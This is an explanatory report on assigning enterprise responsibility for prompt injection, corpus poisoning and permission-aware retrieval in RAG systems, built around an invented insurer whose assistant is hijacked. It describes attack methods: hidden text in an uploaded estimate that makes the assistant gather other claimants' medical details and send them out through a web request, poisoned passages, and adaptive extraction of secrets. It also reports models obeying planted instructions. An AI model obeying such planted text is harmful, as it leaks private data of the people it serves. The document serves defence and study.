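# Who is responsible for prompt injection and retrieval security in an enterprise

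## What can go wrong when an AI system reads outside content, and who could stop it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces words likely to follow it. Its training ends on a certain date and normally includes none of a company's private files. Companies therefore pair the model with a search system, which finds text relevant to a person's question and gives it to the model along with the question. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Assistants that answer from a staff handbook or summarise a customer's correspondence commonly work this way.

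### From a document to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, an ingestion pipeline copies content from the retrieval sources, such as document libraries, mailboxes, ticket systems, databases or the web. It converts the content to plain text, cuts it into passages and stores them in a searchable index. For each passage, it usually also computes an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.

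When an employee types a question, the system also computes an embedding for the question and retrieves the few passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The application then joins its standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages into a single text, the prompt, and the model generates an answer from it. If the developers have connected the model to tools, it can also output a request for an action, such as sending an email or opening a web page. Some systems repeat this process many times, using the results of each search to guide the next.

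*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies two places on this path where trust changes. One is where documents enter the pipeline, because an outsider may have written them and the system stores them. The other is where retrieved passages enter the prompt, because they can then influence whatever the model produces.

### Three failures

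Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions that someone has hidden in retrieved content. The attacker may never touch the system, whereas in a direct injection they type into it. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the tool to approve the application, and the model treats that line as an order. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant and other systems.

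The attack is hard to catch because the person asking the question is usually innocent. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that checks on what users type miss it entirely. A single document can also affect every user whose question retrieves it. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems that plan and use tools, each round of searching is another chance to pick up planted text, and the harm can include unintended tool use and leaked information as well as wrong answers.

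Corpus poisoning means planting false or malicious text in a retrieval source so that the system will retrieve it later. The text need not contain instructions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who wants an assistant to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI. For the attack to work, the search must return the planted passage for that question, and the model must take its answer from it. In one of the paper's tests, which used models of the GPT-4 generation, planting five passages per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. If the planted text does contain instructions, poisoning is a way to deliver an indirect prompt injection.

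Attackers have difficulty getting a search to return their malicious text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary questions never brought up such text unless its writer had shaped it to match them, though attackers who do this can succeed.

The last failure, which needs no attacker, is that the system retrieves content the user is not allowed to see. This can happen when the pipeline logs in with an account that can read everything and the index doesn't keep each file's access permissions. A junior employee who asks about pay bands may then get an answer drawn from the directors' salary review. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the failure can occur even when the model itself is safe. The remedy is permission-aware retrieval, which returns only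 what the person asking is allowed to see. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, recommends it in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, along with strict partitions between groups of users.

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's list of security risks for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the August 2026 edition ranks sensitive information disclosure second and vector and embedding weaknesses, the category that covers the index, ninth. Prompt injection's top ranking rests heavily on practitioners' judgement, since recorded cases are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

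### Why the model cannot simply ignore the planted text

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. Similarly, an operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that the processor won't run what is stored there as code.

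A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives the instructions, question and retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can add a line telling the model to treat everything below it as data, which helps, but that line is part of the same sequence.

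An AI system can follow instructions in outside content even when no one intends an attack. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email program that was told to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When a friendly message about a team-building event asked its reader to reply with a confirmation, the model sent one.

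The same researchers then measured the effect over 9,160 cases. Each case combined a task, a text to process and a small unrelated request whose answer would be easy to spot in the output. In one, the task was to judge the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and the unrelated request was to say what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appeared in the output, the model had carried out the request. Zverev and colleagues tested each request twice, once among the instructions and once inside the text. Among the cases where the model carried out the request as an instruction, they counted how often it ignored the same request in the text. That share was the model's separation score, and no model scored high. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products, but David C was giving the same structural explanation at the end of 2025.

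Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model's architecture that gives a word one numerical form when it belongs to an instruction and a rotated form when it belongs to data. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training, but a better score is weaker than the guarantee a database provides. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* leaves open whether any foolproof prevention exists. David C thinks there may never be one, and would have designers treat the model as a "confused deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls this one "inherently confusable". Designers can limit the damage, but someone must accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all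 controls are in place.

### An insurer's assistant

Brackwater Mutual is an invented home insurer. Its claims staff use an assistant that retrieves from an internal policy wiki, a mailbox to which anyone can send a claim, and the web. The assistant answers questions, drafts letters that a person checks and sends, and opens web pages on its own when it needs them. Every night, the pipeline copies the wiki and the mailbox into a single index, using an account that can read both in full. The index keeps no record of who may see which documents.

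In March a claimant sends in a repair estimate for a flooded kitchen. It contains hidden text addressed to any AI system that processes the file. A claims clerk sees only the prices for floorboards and files the estimate. That night the pipeline copies the whole document, including the hidden text, into the index.

Nothing happens for five weeks, until a claims handler asks the assistant what Brackwater usually pays for water damage to kitchen floors. The estimate is about the same subject, so the search returns it with several genuine claims. The model follows the hidden instructions, searching for other claimants' details and including them in a request for a web page on the attacker's site. The request itself delivers the data to the attacker. The handler gets a sensible answer about kitchen floors. The stolen details include medical notes from injury claims, which the handler could not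 have opened in the claims system.

All three failures occur in this episode: someone poisoned a source, the model followed the planted text, and the search did not apply the limits on the handler's access. The delay also matters for responsibility, because by May the clerk who filed the estimate has no reason to connect it with anything. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports a warning from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, that planted prompts can persist in this way across user sessions and in external stores such as inboxes.

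### Where the chain could have broken

Several groups at Brackwater controlled part of this chain. The data owner is the person or department that decides who may read and change a body of content; for the mailbox, that is the head of claims. The platform team runs the pipeline, the index and the network gateway. The application team built the assistant, including its prompts, tools and retrieval calls. The model team chose and tested the model, which comes from an outside provider.

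| Point in the chain | What could have stopped or limited the attack | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of sources | Keep mail from strangers out of the assistant, or in an index of its own | Data owner, at the application team's request |
| 2. Ingestion | Remove text that a human reader cannot see; label each passage with its origin; hold back suspect files | Platform team |
| 3. Index | Store each passage with the access rights of the original | Platform team, using rights that the data owner sets |
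| 4. Search | Return only what this handler may open | Application team, which makes the call, and platform team, which can enforce it |
| 5. Prompt | Mark retrieved passages as outside material | Application team |
| 6. Model | Train the model to resist planted instructions | Model provider |
| 7. Model choice | Test for resistance before adoption and after each update | Model team |
| 8. Action | Withhold web access while strangers' text is in the prompt, or ask the handler first | Application team |
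| 9. Way out | Block requests to addresses that are not on an approved list | Platform team |
| 10. Records | Log searches and tool use, and investigate odd ones | Application team for the logs, security staff for the investigation |

These controls prevent different failures, so a good one can leave the others just as necessary. Permission-aware retrieval would have stopped the medical notes from leaking, but it would have let the poisoned estimate through because the handler was allowed to read it. A model that resisted the hidden text would still have exposed the injury files to the next handler who asked an ordinary question they happened to answer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the same point about privacy controls, noting that a defence against a model memorising its training data does not protect against over-permissive retrieval.

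For point 8, David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Brackwater would not let an anonymous claimant search other people's claims and post the results to a website, so under this rule the assistant should not be able to do so while processing the claimant's document.

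Nobody at Brackwater can decide who may write on the web, so the web has no data owner inside the company. The nearest thing to an owner is whoever turned on web access.

### Who does the work and who answers for it

"Who is responsible?" can mean who does the work or who answers for the result. Management practice calls the first party responsible and the second accountable. Even if a company hands the work to another team or a supplier, the accountable person still has to explain a failure to the board or a regulator.

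A common way to write this down is a RACI matrix, a table with tasks down the side and parties across the top. Each cell holds a letter: R for responsible, A for accountable, C for consulted (people who give advice before a decision) and I for informed (people who hear about it afterwards). The usual rule is that several parties may share the R on a task, but exactly one has the A. For two of Brackwater's controls it might look like this:

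| Task | Data owner | Platform team | Application team | Model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hidden text from claims mail before indexing | A | R | C | I |
| Limit the outside addresses that the assistant can reach | I | R | A | C |

The platform team does the work in both rows, but a different party is accountable in each. Other assignments are defensible, as long as every row has an A. One could argue that the head of claims knows nothing about hidden text in PDF files and should not answer for its removal, which would move the A in the top row to the platform team.

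Brackwater had no such matrix before the attack, though not because anyone was lazy. The head of claims runs a mailbox that has to accept documents from strangers, since that is how people make claims. Hidden text in an estimate had never caused harm, because clerks don't follow instructions hidden in estimates, and no one told her that the mailbox now fed an AI system that might. The platform team's job is to copy content faithfully. They see deleting parts of a claimant's document as tampering with evidence, and they think judging what documents contain is up to whoever owns them.

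The application team took its passages from a company index, which looked internal and therefore vetted, and used a model that its provider trains to resist injection. The model did well in the model team's tests, but those tests did not include Brackwater's mailbox or web access, which others had yet to build. The provider does not control which mailboxes a customer connects or what permissions the customer grants.

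Each of these positions is reasonable on its own, but each relies on a control that belongs to somebody else. Specialists' tools can reinforce this division. Nouyep and colleagues built a catalogue of 38 attacks and 72 countermeasures for retrieval systems, and divided it into views because it was too large for any one role to use whole. The software architect's view leaves out the business risks. The data protection officer's view shows the risks and countermeasures but leaves out the system components, the attacks and the weaknesses they exploit. These views are sensible for daily work, but they mean that the person who can see what harm a leak would do and the person who can see where the document got in are working from different information.

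Someone also has to accept the remaining risk, but none of these job descriptions includes that task. David C writes that security teams and risk owners need to know that prompt injection is a residual risk that no product can fully remove. The application team at Brackwater knew this in a general way, but the executive who approved the assistant had seen only a demonstration and a budget.

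## How much can the model team and the model provider prevent?

At Brackwater, the model followed instructions hidden in a repair estimate. The model provider and Brackwater's model team both had some influence over that. The provider trains the model and can change anything about it. The model team receives a finished product, usually as an online service, and can choose between products, use the settings the provider offers and test the result. If its tests show that a model follows planted instructions one time in fifty, the team can pick another model or warn the application team, but it can't repair the one it has.

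The division of work between the model team and the provider changes if a company runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, on its own machines. The model team can then fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the company's own examples, and so takes over part of the provider's job. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list among the weaknesses of this stage.

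### Training a model to rank its instructions

Many providers now train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, obeying the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The provider sets the ranking, typically placing the developer's standing instructions first, the user's requests second and retrieved text last. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as models that work this way.

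They also describe how to do this training. The trainer starts with ordinary examples, each made up of a task, a text to work on and a good answer. In half of them, the trainer inserts an instruction into the text, such as an order to print a certain word, but keeps the answer to the original task as the correct one. After thousands of examples, the model has learned to read instructions in the text without carrying them out. A stricter method also shows the model the answer that obeys the planted instruction, and penalises that answer.

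Training gives the model a tendency to resist attacks, not a fixed boundary, so its resistance depends on how closely a new attack resembles the ones it trained on. Providers therefore generate attacks in bulk. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a model that attacks its other models so that developers can fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so customers can no longer learn much from a good score on one of them.

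Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks was weaker than the copy trained on 4,282. At worst, unfamiliar attacks hijacked the first copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the second in 11 of 40. The sample was small and the tasks were chosen because they were easy to attack, but three of the researchers' four set-ups showed the same pattern.

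According to the researchers, once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it repeats the trick thousands of times in new words. If a provider cites thousands of attacks, the model team should therefore ask how many different techniques they contained. When the researchers rewarded their own tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

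### A defence that the customer switches on

Training changes the model for every customer, including those who never give it untrusted text and would rather not lose any quality. Chen and colleagues propose a defence that each customer can turn on or off. The provider creates five new tokens, called DefensiveTokens, that don't correspond to any words. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, which the provider adjusts using the same kind of training examples as above, without changing the rest of the model. Developers put the five tokens before the prompt when their application is about to read outside content.

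A developer couldn't get the same effect by writing a warning. In one of the models tested, the numbers that represent the new tokens were over a hundred times larger in total than those that represent ordinary words, so no sentence could approximate them. The provider has to make the tokens and the application team has to use them. The model team sits between the two, so it is the natural one to find out whether a provider offers them.

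The researchers tested the method on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Across 31,000 cases with handwritten attacks, the average attack success rate fell to 0.24%, compared with 0.20% to 0.51% after full retraining and more than 11% with defences that developers could add by prompting alone. The method was much less effective against an attacker who knew the model's internals and the tokens, and used a computer to search for the string most likely to work. Such attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time with the tokens and 95.2% without them.

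The defence had little effect on answer quality. When an AI judge compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the share of wins fell by 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points for two of the models and rose slightly for the other two. Using 20 tokens made the model that was hardest to protect safer, but increased the drop in its share of wins to 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the defence affects quality on other kinds of work, which is one reason they want it to be optional.

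### What current models let through

Published success rates for prompt injection only make sense alongside the number of attempts. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic tested it on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of test scenarios. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

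Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst injection results, also within 15 attempts. *FrontierBreach*, a separate test by the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and allows five attempts.

| Model | Gray Swan's tests, within 15 attempts | PromptArmor's test, within 5 attempts |
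|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | not given | 91.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | not given |

The Gray Swan column combines the July benchmark with the later tracker, which may not use the same attacks. The choice of model still clearly matters a great deal, with rates from about 2% to over 90%. The choice of test matters too, as Opus 5 failed five times as often in PromptArmor's test as in Gray Swan's, with a third as many attempts. PromptArmor designed its attacks to succeed against the newest models. As a security vendor, it benefits from alarming results, while Anthropic benefits from reassuring ones.

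OpenAI's newest figures use a different scale. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score is the percentage of attacks resisted, almost 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones. The indirect score matters more to an enterprise whose model reads documents from outsiders.

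Results also depend on the kind of work the model is doing. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. Opus 5 did better, at least in browsers, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that result alongside OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never go away entirely.

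A model team can't always find published figures on how well a model resists prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of the four largest American developers and found that Anthropic published injection test results for Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use, while OpenAI published them for GPT-5.5 in one. Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had no comparable document, though it had one public benchmark for its open models. Outside testing fills some of the gap. Gray Swan ran a competition with the British and American governments' AI institutes in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

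### Two hundred attempts

A low attack success rate can still be too high for a system that many strangers can write to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poisoned estimate has a 1% chance of hijacking Brackwater's assistant, and that an attacker sends 200 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

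Real attempts aren't independent, and measured success rates usually climb more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% within ten and over 99% within a hundred.

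The gap arises because an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. Brackwater's 1% could mean that planted text always works on one type of question in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker who kept targeting one randomly chosen type would then have a 1% chance of success, however often they tried. If they spread 200 estimates over 200 randomly chosen types, their chance would be back at 87%.

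The simple calculation is too optimistic for two other reasons. Attackers learn from failures, so their hundredth attempt can be far better than their first, and a document that hijacks the assistant for one claims handler will probably do so for the next. David C advises companies to log and respond to failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. That helps less if the attacker practises on their own account with the same commercial model, because Brackwater would not see those attempts.

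### Defences under an attacker who adapts

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built an attacker that learns in this way. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a model's standing instructions and had a second AI system try to extract them. In each round the attacker sent ten messages, saw the replies, kept its five best attempts and rewrote them. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, mostly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. They scored each leak from 0 to 1 and treated 0.9 as essentially a win for the attacker.

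| Defence | What happened in up to 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| Screening messages for signs of an attack | Reached 0.9 in round 39 |
| Written rules against revealing credentials | Reached 0.9 in round 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | Reached 0.9 in round 84 |
| Labels giving the standing instructions priority | Reached 0.9 in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Reached 0.9 in round 277 |
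| All of these together | 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, none scoring above 0.1 |
| Output filter alone | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |

With no defence, the model leaked everything almost at once, while a configuration that added the filter to all the other defences never leaked. The filter blocks any reply that repeats part of the standing instructions, and because it is ordinary code, an attacker can't persuade it to make an exception. The defences that relied on the model to police itself all failed when used alone, usually with little warning. The attacker would get almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then find a request that worked, such as asking for a script to check whether the secrets had been properly removed.

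The test's result of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches with the secret text, so a reply that spelled out the token letter by letter, or in code, could have passed the filter and counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The attacker in the test was also a user typing into a chat window, and the secrets were in the system prompt, whereas at Brackwater the attacker was a stranger whose text arrived through the search. A filter can look for three known strings far more easily than for any sentence drawn from thousands of medical notes. Deep and several of his co-authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

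The priority labels in the test were also just words in a prompt, not the training that providers carry out, so their failure in round 247 is weak evidence about trained hierarchies. A side experiment tested three models with their normal safety settings on and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three, but it took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, longer than any single prompt-level defence lasted on Gemini. The comparison is rough, because each model also played the attacker against itself, but it suggests that picking a resistant model can delay leaks for longer than careful prompt wording can.

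An earlier study tested twelve published defences that work in or around the model, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to these defences broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite that study, tested whether a control outside the model would fail as easily. They chose Progent, a program that controls a model's actions by checking every tool request against a list of permitted tools and inputs.

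On a small open model, planted instructions succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent. Narisetty and colleagues then attacked Progent's weakest part, the language model that writes and updates the list of permissions, by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the standard one. They suspect that its politer wording also made the assistant less likely to follow the planted instructions, in which case the low rate is partly due to a weak attack.

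With this protection, the share of tasks the system completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. The study has not been peer reviewed, covers one defence and one style of attack, and comes from a company that builds such tools. Checks on actions also cannot stop a poisoned document from leading Brackwater's assistant to tell a handler the wrong payout limit, because the assistant uses no forbidden tool when it does so.

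### The comparison with SQL injection

How much the customer should do depends partly on what kind of problem prompt injection is. AWS's *Prompt injection security*, a documentation page for the Amazon service that rents out models, compares it to SQL injection. By that analogy, customers must prevent prompt injection just as they must prevent SQL injection in the software they build on Amazon's secure database engines. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls the comparison dangerous. Two years before his post, the centre had itself suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

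The analogy with SQL injection holds in one respect that matters for dividing the work, because in both cases the supplier can't see what its customers connect to the product. Narisetty and colleagues also note that developers solved SQL injection by separating commands from data, not by getting better at recognizing malicious queries.

Language models have no equivalent of that fix. Database customers who use it get a guarantee from the engine, so it is fair to blame those who don't. Customers who follow all of Amazon's advice on prompt injection only lower their risk. Some of that advice, such as removing special characters from user input, comes from database security, where a stray quotation mark can turn data into a command. But an English sentence can be an instruction without any special characters. David C similarly warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword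 an instruction in endless ways.

Amazon is right that much of the work must happen in the application, but the analogy doesn't show that the customer can finish that work. The analogy could also mislead the executive who approves Brackwater's assistant into thinking that competent programmers will have removed the risk.

### Should providers carry more?

There is a good case that model providers should make their models resist prompt injection. Only the provider can change how the model treats a planted instruction, and one improvement reaches every customer at once. Otherwise, thousands of companies, many without a security researcher on staff, have to write their own warnings into prompts, which Chen and colleagues found to be among the weakest defences. Some providers in the table above have done far better than others, which suggests that weak models are partly a result of effort or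 priorities. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that a company hosting an open-weight model itself needs to know that the model has reasonable alignment "by default", and he hopes that public rankings will push developers to compete on safety. There is some precedent in SQL injection, which by David C's account peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults.

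Even a perfect provider would lack information that only the customer has. A request to look up a claimant's medical notes is legitimate from an injury specialist but a breach from someone who handles kitchen-floor claims, and the two requests may be worded identically. Narisetty and colleagues treat this as a question of authorisation, because once a model has tools, only the company deploying it can say what it may do. Access filters, for example, must draw on the company's own records of who may see what. No provider now offers a zero rate of successful attacks across all uses, so a customer whose application would be ruined by one success in a thousand can't rely on training alone.

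These arguments are compatible. The evidence supports asking providers for strong default resistance, optional stricter modes, and injection results broken down by type of use and number of attempts, but it doesn't support letting an application depend on any of them. If other people's medical notes would leak when the model follows an injected instruction, Brackwater's application team has to change the application, whatever the provider's score. David C goes further and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

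### When the model changes

A model team's test results apply to one version of one model, and later versions are not always safer. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 50.0% of the time against Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. That difference is well outside the margin of error. For xAI's models, the rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. Variants within one release can also differ. On the benchmark that Anthropic used, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as its predecessor, but the other GPT-5.6 variants were less so. The retraining experiment with the two attack tools shows how a provider could weaken a model while trying to harden it.

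The model team should therefore re-test whenever the provider replaces a version or the company switches to another variant, and after any fine-tuning of its own. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include such regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, among the defences for adapted models. Amazon advises customers to test regularly, but its page doesn't connect this to model changes. If a provider can swap versions without changing the product name, the company needs advance notice or the option to stay on a fixed version while it tests.

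A short test can make a system look safer than it is. If the true success rate of an attack is 1%, a hundred independent attempts will all fail 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Reusing the same attacks also becomes a less useful test over time, as attackers change their methods. Kolter has seen them move to long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. Deep and colleagues found that one defence had leaked only a trivial fragment after 25 rounds but had failed almost completely by round 277, and they recommend at least 50 to 100 rounds with an attacker that adapts.

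The test also has to include the application. Brackwater's good result for the bare model was out of date as soon as anyone connected the claims mailbox or the web, even though the model hadn't changed. A useful re-test would run on a copy of the assistant with a realistic mailbox, the real tools and invented claimants. The model team can't build that copy without the application team, and it needs to know when the application team adds a tool. Someone also needs the authority to hold back a new version that does worse, or to return to the old one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of any way to return to an earlier version among the weaknesses of deployed systems.

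## Who decides and enforces what the system may retrieve for each user?

A provider can't train a model to determine whether a user is allowed to read the passages in its prompt. Someone has to decide that before the search returns any text, and nobody at Brackwater had done so.

Search software ranks passages by how well they match the question, and by default it doesn't check whether the user may read them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how AI agents store information, notes that an embedding "carries no notion of who may read it". In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) loaded 300 invented documents from three departments into one system, then sent it 300 questions in which a member of one department asked about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the questions brought back at least one passage that the person had no right to see. Adding the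 check reduced this to zero and made each search about 19 milliseconds longer. Arceo and Narsing work for Red Hat and were testing software they help to build, but that gives little reason to doubt the result without the check, since nothing in that set-up could have stopped the leak.

### From the owner's decision to the search result

Permission-aware retrieval takes four steps, which at Brackwater would fall to three parties:

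1. The head of injury claims, as data owner, decides that only injury specialists may open the injury files, and sets that permission in the claims system.
2. The platform team's pipeline copies the permission along with the text, so that every passage from an injury file carries the label "injury specialists".
3. When a handler asks a question, the application team's code sends the search service the question and proof of the handler's identity, usually a token from the staff sign-in system.
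4. The search service, which the platform team runs, looks up the handler's groups and returns only passages whose labels match one of them. The model never receives the rest.

Arceo and Narsing write the condition in step 4 as a set. For a user *u* and a question *q*, the search may return

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where *D* is the whole collection, *d* is one document, θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and P is the permission rule. Ordinary retrieval applies only the half about relevance.

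The steps separate deciding what each user may retrieve from enforcing it. Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* says that the index should apply decisions from the company's central identity system rather than make its own. Okta sells sign-in and identity systems, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this, but the advice suits Brackwater. If five applications each kept their own list of injury specialists, the lists would soon differ, and the head of injury claims would have to correct all five.

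### Before the search, after it, or in the prompt

A search service can apply the permission rule before or after it ranks passages. If it filters first, it compares the question only with passages the handler may read. If it filters afterwards, it ranks the whole index, takes the best matches and discards the forbidden ones.

Filtering after the search can leave the handler with nothing. Suppose she may read one passage in fifty, and the search takes the best 25 before filtering. On average, half a passage survives, even if the index holds ten good answers she may read. Arceo and Narsing tested this with a small database that can't filter before it searches. The search fetched five times as many passages as it needed, then filtered them. With an index of 100 passages, users got everything they should have. They got 10% of what they should have at 1,000 passages and 0.2% at 50,000. Nothing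 leaked at any size, but an assistant that misses this much is useless, so Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter first.

Nothing leaked because the filter ran on the server, before any passage reached the prompt. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which fetching first and checking later exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of basic queries. Both results can be right if the experiment counted passages as exposed when they left the database before the check ran.

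Security also depends on whose code does the filtering. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks when the application managed its own searches, provided that it called the filtered route. A buggy or hijacked application could call an unfiltered one, and the leaks would return. When the server manages the searches, the application can choose the query but can't skip the check. That is an argument for giving enforcement to the platform team, because the company then has one filter to get right instead of one for each application. However, in the same tests, applications that managed their own searches handled about twice as many requests per second at high load.

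*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) argues that the database itself should enforce the rules on what each user may retrieve. The paper compares filtering in application code with filtering in a PostgreSQL database, using 50,000 documents and 20 groups of users. In 1,000 queries, the application-filtered system leaked data twice (0.2%) and the database-filtered system never did. Liu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that filters in the database engine remove leakage between groups of users. The result is thin evidence for how often leaks happen, because there were only two and the test simulated bugs in the application's filter. It does show that a database rule still holds when a programmer's filter fails. However, this protection depends on administrators attaching the rule to the table. The paper's sample query has the permission condition written into the query,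 where a programmer could leave it out.

The remaining option is to give the model everything and ask it to withhold what the user may not see. Okta lists this as a common mistake. Deep and colleagues wrote instructions to protect three secrets in a prompt, and all of them failed when used alone. A filter on the model's output does little better if it only looks for copied text. Liu and colleagues tested one that removed short runs of text matching a protected source, and word-for-word copying of longer passages fell to zero. But a person who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one small model. After a single question the figure was 3.3%, so a test that asked only one question would have made the filter look effective.

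A middle course is to have a language model judge each request against a description of the user's job. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that asks a model which roles might reasonably ask a given question, compares them with the user's role, and later checks the answer in the same way. This lets a manager describe a role in plain language, and nobody has to label documents. Real companies don't publish their permission records, so the researchers tested the filter on 389 questions about spells in the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a wizard, for instance, may see only wizards' spells.

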